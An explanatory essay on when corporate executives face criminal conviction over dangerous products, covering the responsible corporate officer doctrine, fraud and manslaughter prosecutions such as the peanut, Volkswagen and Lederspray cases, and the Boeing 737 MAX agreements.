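Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 to 2010, tests of the hens and barns came back positive for salmonella increasingly often. The company tested its eggs only once in that time, in April 2009, and the result was negative. Until July 2010, no rule required it to test eggs after a positive barn test. By then its eggs were making people ill, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell sick that year.

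In August 2010, FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. Investigators also learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed a government inspector to release eggs that had failed quality checks. The company pleaded guilty to bribery and two food offences. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

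The appeals judges upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Murphy (no relation to the Justice Murphy who dissented in *Dotterweich*) rejected the DeCosters' claim that they were being imprisoned for their employees' actions. In her view, the law held them accountable for their own failure to fix conditions they knew about. She also applied the usual test for public welfare offences, crimes that legislatures create to control dangerous goods or activities and that may require no guilty mind. Such a crime is constitutional if the penalty is relatively small, a conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended the result. She concluded that three months for a misdemeanour met that test.

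Her point about reputation would be weaker in a drug case. She observed that the record showed no further civil penalties the DeCosters might face, whereas the Purdue executives faced more than a decade of exclusion.

Judge Gruender cast the second vote to uphold the sentences, for a narrower reason. He agreed that imprisoning people merely for their subordinates' violations would raise serious constitutional doubts. But he read *Park* as requiring negligence, and the trial judge had found that the DeCosters knew or should have known of the risks and the remedies. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought prison required a guilty mind and described the conduct as "almost wholly nonculpable". He stressed that neither Supreme Court case had involved a prison sentence. Lower courts had nevertheless approved prison terms before, including three months for the president of another egg business in 1943 and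 nine months for an executive in Pennsylvania in 2011.

The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, and in 2017 it declined to hear the case.

### Is it punishment without blame?

The dispute over the DeCosters' sentences centered on an objection critics have raised since the doctrine began, that it makes criminals of people who have done nothing wrong. In a brief supporting the DeCosters, the Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, argued that if judges can impose prison under the doctrine, every executive has reason to fear imprisonment for acts beyond their control.

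Under *Park*, an officer who had no power to prevent a violation can raise that as a defense. Chief Justice Burger wrote that responsibility for a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness". The officer is to blame for having the power to protect the public and not using it. The officer also took the job voluntarily, and customers have no practical way to inspect the warehouse.

That answers Cato's complaint about acts beyond an executive's control well, but it does not address the careful officer. Suppose a food company's chief executive hires competent staff, pays for regular inspections and acts on every warning, but a contaminated batch still gets out. One more inspection would have caught it. The executive was not powerless, but probably was not negligent either. Burger's phrase "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" supports conviction, while Stewart's and Gruender's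 reading supports acquittal. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the offence to wilful violations and gross negligence, but Congress dropped the amendment before the bill became law. That suggests a prosecutor need not prove gross negligence, but it does not settle whether they must prove ordinary negligence.

The best-known defendants since *Dotterweich* are not very good examples of blameless executives. Park had received a warning about another warehouse, and the DeCosters had years of positive tests. Dotterweich's own case is more troubling, because the dissenters found no evidence that he was personally at fault. The DeCosters' prison sentences also raise a procedural worry. They were justified partly by a judge's finding of negligence, which no jury had to make beyond reasonable doubt. The judge needed only to think negligence more likely than not, because the DeCosters had agreed to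 that standard when they pleaded guilty.

### How often prosecutors use it

Prosecutions seem to be rare, although there appears to be no official count. Marler, in *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*, calls *Park* "seldom used", and as a lawyer known for suing food companies he has no obvious reason to understate how often it is used. Since 2011 the FDA's procedures manual has listed factors for its staff to consider before recommending such a case, including whether the violation was obvious, whether it was part of a pattern and whether it could harm the public. In practice these factors screen out many of the blameless officers whom the legal test might catch, but they are only guidance.

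Defendants who are prosecuted now face a greater risk of jail than they once did. Fleder thought in 2012 that someone who pleaded guilty under *Park* was more likely to go to jail than in the 1970s or 1980s. In 2020 a federal judge sentenced Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, to six months in prison for the misdemeanour.

Federal policy has since moved the other way. President Trump's *Executive Order 14294*, signed on 9 May 2025, calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. It says prosecutors should focus on people accused of knowing that their conduct was unlawful, though the doctrine does not require such knowledge. Agencies must publish a list of the regulations they can enforce through criminal penalties, with the mental element for each. The order "strongly" discourages prosecution under any regulation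 not on the list.

Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) called this a significant shift with particular implications for the food and drug laws. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) likewise said it might matter especially to companies the FDA regulates. But Latham & Watkins (2025), another law firm, warned that the practical effects might be limited, and the order's wording gives some support to that view. It defines a criminal regulatory offence as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, whereas Congress wrote the crime in *Park* and *DeCoster* into the Act itself. The order cannot amend the Act, it gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and a later president could revoke it.

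The order also lists what agencies should consider before referring a case to prosecutors: the harm or risk of harm, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge of the industry, and any awareness that the conduct was illegal. An executive who did not know of the violation will often benefit from the last factor, but harm and industry expertise could easily count against the head of a drug company. Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* reports that HHS adopted a similar policy in June 2025. In its inventory of offences, HHS listed seven FDA offences as strict liability, all punishable by a fine, prison or both.

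Prosecutors still charge executives under the Act. In October 2026 Gary Becker, who owned and ran ScriptSourcing, pleaded guilty to causing misbranded drugs to enter interstate commerce, according to the Justice Department's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026). But an owner who runs the business is much easier to prosecute than a distant chief executive like Park. The order probably makes prosecution of distant executives less likely while it lasts, but the legal test is the same as it was in 1975.

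### Which laws carry the doctrine

The doctrine is strongest under the food and drug law, which also covers medical devices and cosmetics. Some environmental statutes include a version of it. The criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act apply to "any responsible corporate officer", the kind of explicit warning the *Dotterweich* dissenters had wanted. Crimes under these two acts still require at least negligence, and many require knowledge.

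If a statute requires knowledge, an officer cannot be convicted because of their position alone. In United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil (1991), a federal appeals court overturned a company president's conviction for knowingly transporting hazardous waste to a site that lacked the right permit. His responsibilities could be evidence that he knew about the shipments, but the jury still had to find that he did. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" Means* predicts that the 2025 order may lead to fewer environmental prosecutions, focused on egregious and intentional misconduct.

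Outside these fields, courts generally presume that a crime requires a mental element even when the statute does not include one. In Staples v. United States (1994), the defendant owned a rifle altered to fire automatically. Federal law made it a crime to possess such a weapon without registering it, but did not specify what the owner had to know. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not been required to prove that he knew the rifle could fire automatically. The Court reasoned that although guns are dangerous, many Americans own them lawfully, and that the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Without the presumption, a vaguely worded statute could criminalize many people who had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

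The doctrine applies only where a legislature has made the violation itself a crime and has either dispensed with proof of knowledge or expressly included responsible officers. It does not override a statute's requirement of knowledge. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, punishes directors and officers for knowing and wilful violations, so a chief executive who never learned that a household heater could catch fire commits no crime under it, whatever their authority. Nor can prosecutors use the doctrine in place of the mental state required for fraud or manslaughter. It could apply to an AI statute only on the same terms.

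## When have people gone to prison for what they did about a dangerous product?

The longest prison terms over dangerous products have gone to people who knew of the danger and deceived someone about it. Prosecutors could prove what each defendant knew or intended, so they did not need the responsible corporate officer doctrine to convict them.

American prosecutors can choose from several crimes that require such proof. Wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property by deception using electronic communications such as email, carries up to 20 years in prison. Lying to a federal agency is a crime even when the liar gains nothing, and so is conspiring to obstruct an agency's work by deceit. Each normally carries up to five years. Some safety statutes also punish people who knowingly and wilfully fail to report a defect. Manslaughter, which state prosecutors usually handle, requires proof that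 the defendant caused a particular death, typically through recklessness or gross negligence.

Fraud is often the easiest of these to prove in a product case. The prosecutor has to show a deception, an intent to defraud and money or property at stake, but doesn't have to show which jar or car injured which customer.

### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut products to companies that used them in crackers, pet food and many other goods. According to WKAR (2015), a Michigan public radio station, salmonella in its peanut butter was linked to nine deaths and 714 other illnesses. Prosecutors charged Stewart Parnell, the company's owner and president; his brother Michael, a food broker; and Mary Wilkerson, the quality control manager at its Georgia plant.

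The evidence against Parnell was unusually direct. The company sent customers certificates stating that its products were free of salmonella when the laboratory had found salmonella in the batch or had not tested it. When Parnell learned in 2007 that the results for one shipment were late, he emailed "just ship it" and added that he could not afford to lose another customer. Two plant managers pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* describes the crime as a conspiracy to defraud customers by shipping contaminated products before the test results arrived and by falsifying results. Staff also misled federal inspectors investigating the outbreak, which led to charges of obstruction of justice.

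In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of 67 counts, and the following year a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother received 20 years and Wilkerson five. The ABA Journal's *Peanut executive avoids maximum 803-year sentence in food-safety case* quotes the judge as blaming the crimes on "the desire to profit and to protect profits". At the hearing Parnell acknowledged problems at the plant, but according to Food Safety Magazine's *28 Years in Prison for Georgia Peanut Executive* he did not address the emails and records that proved what he knew. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2018.

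Prosecutors never charged any of the three with killing or sickening anybody, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015) pointed out. The case was a fraud because of the false certificates, although it attracted so much attention because of the deaths. Recommended sentences for fraud under the federal guidelines also rise steeply with the money lost and the number of victims, so Parnell's sentence was more than a hundred times as long as the three months the DeCosters got for selling contaminated eggs.

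### The Gree dehumidifiers

Gree USA imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company. Some overheated and caught fire, and CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers* puts the total at more than 450 fires. Prosecutors charged Gree USA's chief executive, Charley Loh, and its chief administrative officer, Simon Chu, who each owned part of the company.

According to the indictment, as summarised in Mondaq's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure*, a customer sent Loh and Chu a video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. By September they had received several reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately, which the agency's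 rules define as within 24 hours. Loh and Chu kept selling the machines for at least six months before reporting the problem.

In November 2023, the jury convicted both men of failing to report the defect and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC but, according to MyNewsLA, acquitted them of wire fraud. Jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts, but they may have distinguished the charges because wire fraud required proof of a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, while the reporting offence only required proof that the men knowingly and wilfully failed to report.

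In June 2025 the judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* calls the case the first of its kind, although the Act dates from 1972. In a separate case, Gree USA pleaded guilty, and the Gree companies together agreed to pay $91 million.

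### Manslaughter

Manslaughter charges are rarer, because a prosecutor has to connect the defendant's conduct to each death. That requirement mattered a great deal in the case of the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy. In 2012 the pharmacy shipped mouldy steroid injections that gave hundreds of people fungal infections, and more than 60 of them died. Federal prosecutors charged Barry Cadden, the part-owner and head pharmacist, and Glenn Chin, who supervised the rooms where staff made the drugs. Staff had used expired ingredients, falsified cleaning records and shipped drugs before the test results came back.

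Two federal juries convicted Cadden and Chin of racketeering and fraud in 2017, but neither jury found them responsible for second-degree murder, which prosecutors had alleged as part of the racketeering. Cadden's federal sentence was eventually 14 and a half years and Chin's ten and a half. Michigan then prosecuted both men over 11 patients who had died there. In 2024, 12 years after the outbreak, they pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. These were the first convictions of anyone for causing a death. Cadden received 10 to 15 years and Chin seven and a half to 15.

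### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the Volkswagen case, nobody could identify the particular people who were harmed. Software in millions of the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut nitrogen oxide emissions during them, but emissions were far higher on the road. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra air pollution up to then would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

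The two men who went to prison in America were neither board members nor owners. James Liang, an engineer, helped design the software and attended meetings at which Volkswagen misled American regulators about it. He pleaded guilty, cooperated with the investigation and was sentenced in 2017 to 40 months in prison, four more than prosecutors had asked for.

Oliver Schmidt ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, which dealt with those regulators. In 2014, after researchers had found suspiciously high emissions on the road, he wrote to a colleague that they should first decide whether to be honest, and that "if we are not honest, everything stays as it is". The following summer he met a Californian official and concealed the software. FBI agents arrested him at Miami airport as he returned to Germany from a holiday. He too pleaded guilty, and was sentenced to seven years in prison.

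American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. German prosecutors charged him separately. They say he knew of the illegal software well before American regulators exposed it in September 2015, while he says he learned of it only shortly before, according to ABC News' *Former Volkswagen boss Winterkorn goes on trial over diesel cars*. His trial opened in Braunschweig in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. In July 2025 the court suspended the proceedings on health grounds, as The Independent's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* reported. No court has decided whether he is guilty. The proceedings were still suspended in November 2026, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* says it is unclear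 whether they will ever resume.

In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the same court convicted four other former managers of fraud. A former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, according to DW, the German broadcaster. The former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months, and the other two received suspended sentences. None of the four convictions is final yet, because an appeal is pending. In 2023, a Munich court gave a suspended sentence to Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). Stadler had admitted letting sales continue when he had reason to suspect that the cars contained the software.

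Other suspects have avoided trial. In a case that began with 11 suspects, prosecutors dropped proceedings against eight in return for payments. A German newspaper reported that one of the eight was a former head of Volkswagen's American business, who paid €48,500.

### Lederspray and the managers who voted together

Germany's leading case on criminal liability for products concerns a spray for waterproofing leather. From late 1980, a manufacturer received reports that people had trouble breathing after using its sprays, and some developed fluid in their lungs. According to a case summary by Kirsch (2010) in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, the company changed the recipe early in 1981 and briefly stopped production and sales that April, but the reports continued.

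On 12 May 1981 the four managing directors held a special meeting, where their chief chemist told them that tests had found no toxic ingredient. They decided to improve the warnings on the cans and commission more research, but not to recall the sprays unless the research proved them dangerous. The heads of two subsidiaries that sold the sprays accepted the decision, and more customers fell ill.

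Prosecutors charged the managers with causing bodily injury. Nobody identified the harmful substance, and every manager could argue that his own vote had changed nothing. In its 1990 *Lederspray-Urteil* (leather spray judgment), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, rejected both defences and largely upheld the managers' convictions.

On the first point, the judges held that a court may find that a product caused an injury without knowing which ingredient was responsible, if it can rule out the other possible causes. Critics objected that this let a trial court settle a question that scientific experts still disagreed about.

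The second defence is that no single director's vote made a difference. Suppose a recall needs a majority of the four directors, and all four vote against it. If any one of them had voted for it, the recall would still have failed by three votes to one. A court that asked only whether each person's vote made a difference would have to acquit all four, even though their votes together prevented the recall.

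The judges held that the managers were guilty of intentional injury from the May meeting onwards, because they recognised the danger and accepted it. They had acted jointly, so each was responsible for the whole decision. Earlier injuries involved only negligence, but the judges reasoned that a manager could not avoid liability by arguing that his colleagues would have neglected their duty too. Each had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall. On that reasoning, a director who argues and votes for a recall but is outvoted has a defence, which he would not have if he had said nothing.

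The judgment also made it harder for managers to rely on the division of work between them. A finance director can normally leave product safety to a colleague, but in a crisis that affects the whole company, the entire management is responsible. The managers could be held responsible even if they had not been careless when they first sold the spray, because putting a dangerous product on the market gave them a duty to protect the people who might use it.

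The judgment left some problems of collective decisions unsolved. *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* (2014) still names proof of causation and the responsibility of individual board members as the two main difficulties in this area of German law. Woerner (2017) discusses decisions where no individual's influence can be identified, and asks whether Germany, which can fine companies but not convict them of crimes, needs a criminal law for companies.

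### General Motors and Takata

The ignition switch in about 2.6 million General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken more than ten years to recall the cars. He reported in 2014 that engineers had known about the stalling since the cars went on sale but had treated it as an inconvenience, partly because they did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. Other employees investigated crashes in which airbags had failed but did not connect the failures to the switch. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number, which misled colleagues trying to work out why only older cars had the problem. He denied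 knowing of the change when testifying in a civil case in 2013, and later told Valukas that he did not remember approving it.

Valukas also described habits that made it unclear who was responsible. Managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing to a plan that nobody in the room intended to carry out. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

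In 2015 GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file charges against a company but drop them later if it meets set conditions. Boeing made the same kind of deal over the 737 MAX. GM paid $900 million and admitted that some of its staff had understood the danger by the spring of 2012, almost two years before the recall. Prosecutors charged no individuals in the GM case. But a driver in Texas, Candice Anderson, had already pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide after her passenger died in one of these cars. A judge cleared her in 2014.

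Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor in charge, pointed to gaps in the law on car safety. A car maker has five working days to report a safety defect, but missing that deadline leads only to civil penalties. Loh and Chu went to prison for a shorter delay because dehumidifiers are covered by a different statute, which allows criminal penalties.

Takata's case was nearly the reverse. Its airbag inflators contained a chemical that could deteriorate in heat and humidity and then explode, firing metal fragments at the driver. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and others elsewhere. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud for giving car makers false test data, and agreed to pay $1 billion. Prosecutors also charged three executives, alleging that they had exchanged emails about manipulating the data, including one that said there was no choice but to do so. The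 three men were in Japan when the charges became public, and no American court has convicted any of them.

| Case | People charged | Evidence of knowledge | Deception | Outcome for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation: nine deaths, 714 other illnesses | Owner, his brother, managers | Emails, test results, two insiders' testimony | False certificates to customers | Owner 28 years; brother 20; quality manager 5 |
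| Gree: more than 450 fires | Two executives who were part-owners | Customer's video, reports of fires | Hiding the defect from the regulator | Guilty of failure to report and conspiracy, not wire fraud; 40 and 38 months |
| New England Compounding Center: more than 60 deaths | Head pharmacist, supervising pharmacist and others | Laboratory and cleaning records, staff testimony | False claims about how it made its drugs | Long federal terms for fraud; later manslaughter convictions |
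| Volkswagen, US: air pollution | Engineer, compliance manager, senior managers | Emails, design work | Lies to regulators | Two men received 40 months and 7 years; Winterkorn never tried there |
| Volkswagen, Germany: same software | Dozens of managers and engineers | Documents, testimony | Selling cars as legal | Four convictions in 2025, under appeal; Winterkorn's trial suspended; other trials continuing |
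| Lederspray: lung injuries | Managing directors and others | Injury reports, special meeting | None needed | Managers' convictions largely upheld |
| GM: 124 deaths | Nobody | Scattered among engineers, lawyers and investigators | Company admitted concealment | None |
| Takata: at least 28 US deaths | Three executives | Alleged emails about altering data | Alleged false test data | No US convictions |

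### Do documents and lies explain the convictions?

One explanation for these results is that people go to prison when there is written proof that they knew of a danger and lied about it, and avoid prison when the knowledge was spread across many people. The American convictions fit this explanation well. Parnell, Schmidt, Loh and Chu had each received clear warnings, and all of them hid what they knew from someone who had a right to be told. The lie itself is useful evidence that a person knew of the risk, because people rarely conceal a risk they haven't noticed.

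Suppose that one employee of a heater company knows that its heaters overheat, a second knows that the cut-off switch fails in cold weather, and a third signs a certificate stating that the heater is safe. Together they know that the certificate is false, but the signer does not. Prosecutors cannot convict an individual by adding up what colleagues knew, but they may be able to convict the company that way. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew to decide what their employer knew. Other courts have been wary of doing this when a crime requires an intent to deceive.

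But ignorance is not always a defence. Under the rule of wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who suspects that a heater is dangerous and tells the laboratory not to send its report could therefore be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. The rule would not make an executive guilty of that crime if they never suspected the danger, even if the company shared information badly.

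Takata fits the explanation less well. Evidence of dishonesty leads to prison only if the conduct is a crime and prosecutors can get custody of the defendant. If the indictment is accurate, Takata's three executives lied and left written proof, but they were outside the United States and were not convicted there. Schmidt might also have avoided an American prison if he had not taken his holiday in the United States. GM's engineers benefited from a gap in the statute as well as from the scattered knowledge.

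In Lederspray, by contrast, the managers were guilty because they knew customers were being hurt, had a duty to act and did too little. They were not convicted of lying to anyone, and they had a chemist's advice that seemed to support them. The meeting mattered because everyone who could order a recall was there and heard the same facts. Sending a company's worst safety reports to the whole board makes it much easier to prove what each director knew, but it also gives the directors a better chance of preventing the harm.

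Company size may explain who went to prison as much as the documents do. Parnell, Cadden, Loh and Chu all owned at least part of a fairly small business and were close to its daily work, so the people who received the warnings could also stop the sales. At Volkswagen and GM, several layers of management separated the engineers who understood the defect from the people with authority over the whole company. The Volkswagen employees sentenced to prison in America were in the middle of that hierarchy. These famous cases are also not a random sample. Prosecutors seldom publish their reasons for not charging someone, and they are more likely to bring charges when they already have incriminating emails, so nobody can tell from these cases how often written proof leads to a conviction.

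The remaining Volkswagen trials will show whether German prosecutors, given enough time, can overcome the problem of scattered knowledge. The last of them opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the software and failing in their duty to stop the company from making and selling the cars. As in Lederspray, the alleged wrong includes a failure to act. The court has scheduled more than 150 days of hearings, up to December 2028.

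## Why was no one convicted over the Boeing 737 MAX?

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived its US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but no court has convicted anyone. Prosecutors tried one employee, a mid-level pilot, and the jury acquitted him. They also charged the company but later dropped the charge. Boeing's chief executive paid $1 million to settle a civil case about what he had told the public after the crashes. No one was convicted partly because knowledge of the problem was scattered across the company, as it was at General Motors.

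### What Boeing told the regulator

The MAX was a new version of a much older aircraft, with larger engines that affected how it handled. Boeing added flight control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, but engineers extended it to low speeds late in development.

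Some FAA officials decided whether the plane's design met safety standards, while others, in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. The training decision was worth a lot of money because airlines did not want to pay for simulator sessions. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator sessions.

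Boeing employees told the officials responsible for safety standards that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The training officials, who did not hear about this, published their report on the MAX in July 2017 with every reference to MCAS deleted. American airlines had to base their training on that report, so their manuals and courses did not mention MCAS either, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

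On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases a single faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. The United States grounded the MAX soon after the second crash.

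There are two common explanations of the crashes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributed them to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. A Seattle Times article, republished by AviationPros as *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, instead names the software's poor design as the main cause. The explanations are compatible, since better-trained pilots might have saved a badly designed plane, but they place responsibility on different people. Engineers and their managers were responsible for the design. A small group of technical pilots dealt with the FAA about training, and prosecutors built their case on the training.

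### The 2021 agreement

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the training officials about MCAS. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company. Like the General Motors deal, it put the case on hold, this time for three years. If prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken its promises, they could take Boeing to trial and use its admissions as evidence.

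Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion to airlines that had bought the MAX, or about 70% of the total;
- $500 million to the families of the people who died, or about 20%;
- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, or just under 10%.

The company also promised to improve its systems for preventing fraud. It accepted legal responsibility for what its employees had done and agreed not to dispute the facts if the case went to trial.

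Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, an outsider who checks whether a company is keeping its promises. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, they gave three reasons. First, the misconduct was not widespread, few employees had taken part and senior management had not facilitated it. Second, although two technical pilots had deceived the FAA, other employees had told different FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Third, Boeing had improved its controls. Prosecutors noted separately that it had replaced much of its top leadership.

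Prosecutors wrote the statement about senior management to explain why Boeing did not need a monitor, and no court had tested it. The Seattle Times article therefore overstates the case when it says the agreement "explicitly exonerated" senior management. The statement was still unusually helpful to any executive who worried about being charged.

The victims' families learned about the agreement only when it became public. In February 2020 their representative had asked the Justice Department about the case, and officials had said Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised for what it called an "inadvertent internal miscommunication". Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on the Ethiopian flight, rejected the idea that two employees had acted on their own. She told Michigan Public (2022) that the deception "came from the top down" and that the motive was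 profit.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, who had been chief technical pilot for the MAX. He is still the only Boeing employee charged over the crashes. His job was to recommend to the FAA how pilots should be trained and what their manuals should include. He worked with simulators and, despite his title, was neither a test pilot nor an engineer.

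Prosecutors alleged that Forkner discovered the extension of MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the training officials. The prosecutors said airlines therefore paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars for planes while lacking important information about them. The indictment contained six counts, but the jury considered only four, all of wire fraud.

The prosecution relied heavily on chat messages between Forkner and his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson. Forkner compared FAA officials at a technical briefing to "dogs watching TV". He also said he had talked Lion Air out of full simulator training for its pilots, and called the airline's staff "idiots" for requesting it. Most importantly, in November 2016 he told Gustavsson that MCAS seemed to have activated at low speed in a simulator, and wrote, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)."

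That message is weaker evidence of fraud than it appears. If Forkner had misled the FAA "unknowingly", his earlier statements were not fraud, so the prosecution had to show that he then learned the truth and deliberately kept quiet.

To do so, it called David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer. Loffing testified that Forkner phoned him some time after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he told Forkner it did. Stacey Klein, who dealt with Forkner for the FAA, testified that he "lied" and never told her about the change. He had repeatedly assured her that pilots would never encounter the conditions that activated MCAS and that the manuals could leave it out.

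Forkner's lawyers argued that nobody had told him about the change and that he learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Their one witness, the test pilot Barry St. Germain, said the simulator had malfunctioned. Forkner had reported the fault at the time, and St. Germain had arranged to have it fixed. St. Germain also said that MCAS could not have activated on a real plane in the conditions Forkner was simulating.

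The lawyers also attacked Loffing's account of the telephone call. Nobody had produced an email, text or memo that mentioned it. The lawyers did have documents showing that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group an old description of MCAS, which did not include the extension to low speeds.

The trial lasted less than four days, and on 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict means only that prosecutors had not proved his knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. Forkner's messages showed his attitude to the regulators and his surprise in the simulator, but for what he knew afterwards, prosecutors depended on Loffing's memory of a telephone call. In the peanut case, by contrast, Stewart Parnell's emails were about the very shipments he was accused of lying about.

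### The collapse of the case against Boeing

Boeing's three-year agreement was due to end on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at Boeing's factory and reinstalled it without the bolts that hold it in place.

In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), their complaint was that Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud controls to manufacturing; they did not allege a new fraud. When Boeing delivers a plane, it certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs the certificate relies on the factory's records. Boeing knew that those records could be wrong, especially when workers did jobs out of order,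 but had done too little about it. Prosecutors also found that senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing that risk.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement* lists the other terms, including three years' probation and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a provision about considering diversity when choosing the monitor.

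This refusal helped Boeing. Prosecutors now needed a new deal to get a guilty plea, and the company was free to challenge the charge (Fortune, 2025). The two sides negotiated for six months, during which Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On 29 May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement instead of a plea deal. Prosecutors promised not to pursue the case as long as Boeing met the agreement's conditions. Because they had already charged the company, they also had to ask the judge to dismiss the charge.

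| | 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 2024 plea agreement | 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | None | Guilty plea to conspiracy | None |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | Amount left to the judge | A further $444.5 million |
| Spending on compliance and safety | No fixed amount | $455 million | $455 million |
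| Outside supervision | No monitor | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant whom Boeing chooses |
| What happened | Prosecutors found a breach in May 2024 | Judge rejected it in December 2024 | Judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

The new money for families came to about $1.28 million for each person who died. Boeing's directors also had to meet with any families who wanted to.

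Prosecutors argued that this deal gave the public more than an uncertain trial could. Boeing would pay what they calculated to be the maximum fine, compensate families promptly and keep improving its controls, and the FAA would watch it more closely. If a jury acquitted Boeing, the company might face no further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it, the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports.

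Other families asked Judge O'Connor to refuse the dismissal. They argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was below the true maximum, and that nobody independent would supervise the company. They also objected that prosecutors had signed a binding promise not to prosecute before the judge had ruled. Under the agreement, that promise would have held even if he had refused to dismiss the charge. He could have kept the case open but not forced prosecutors to try it. He declined the families' request to appoint a special prosecutor.

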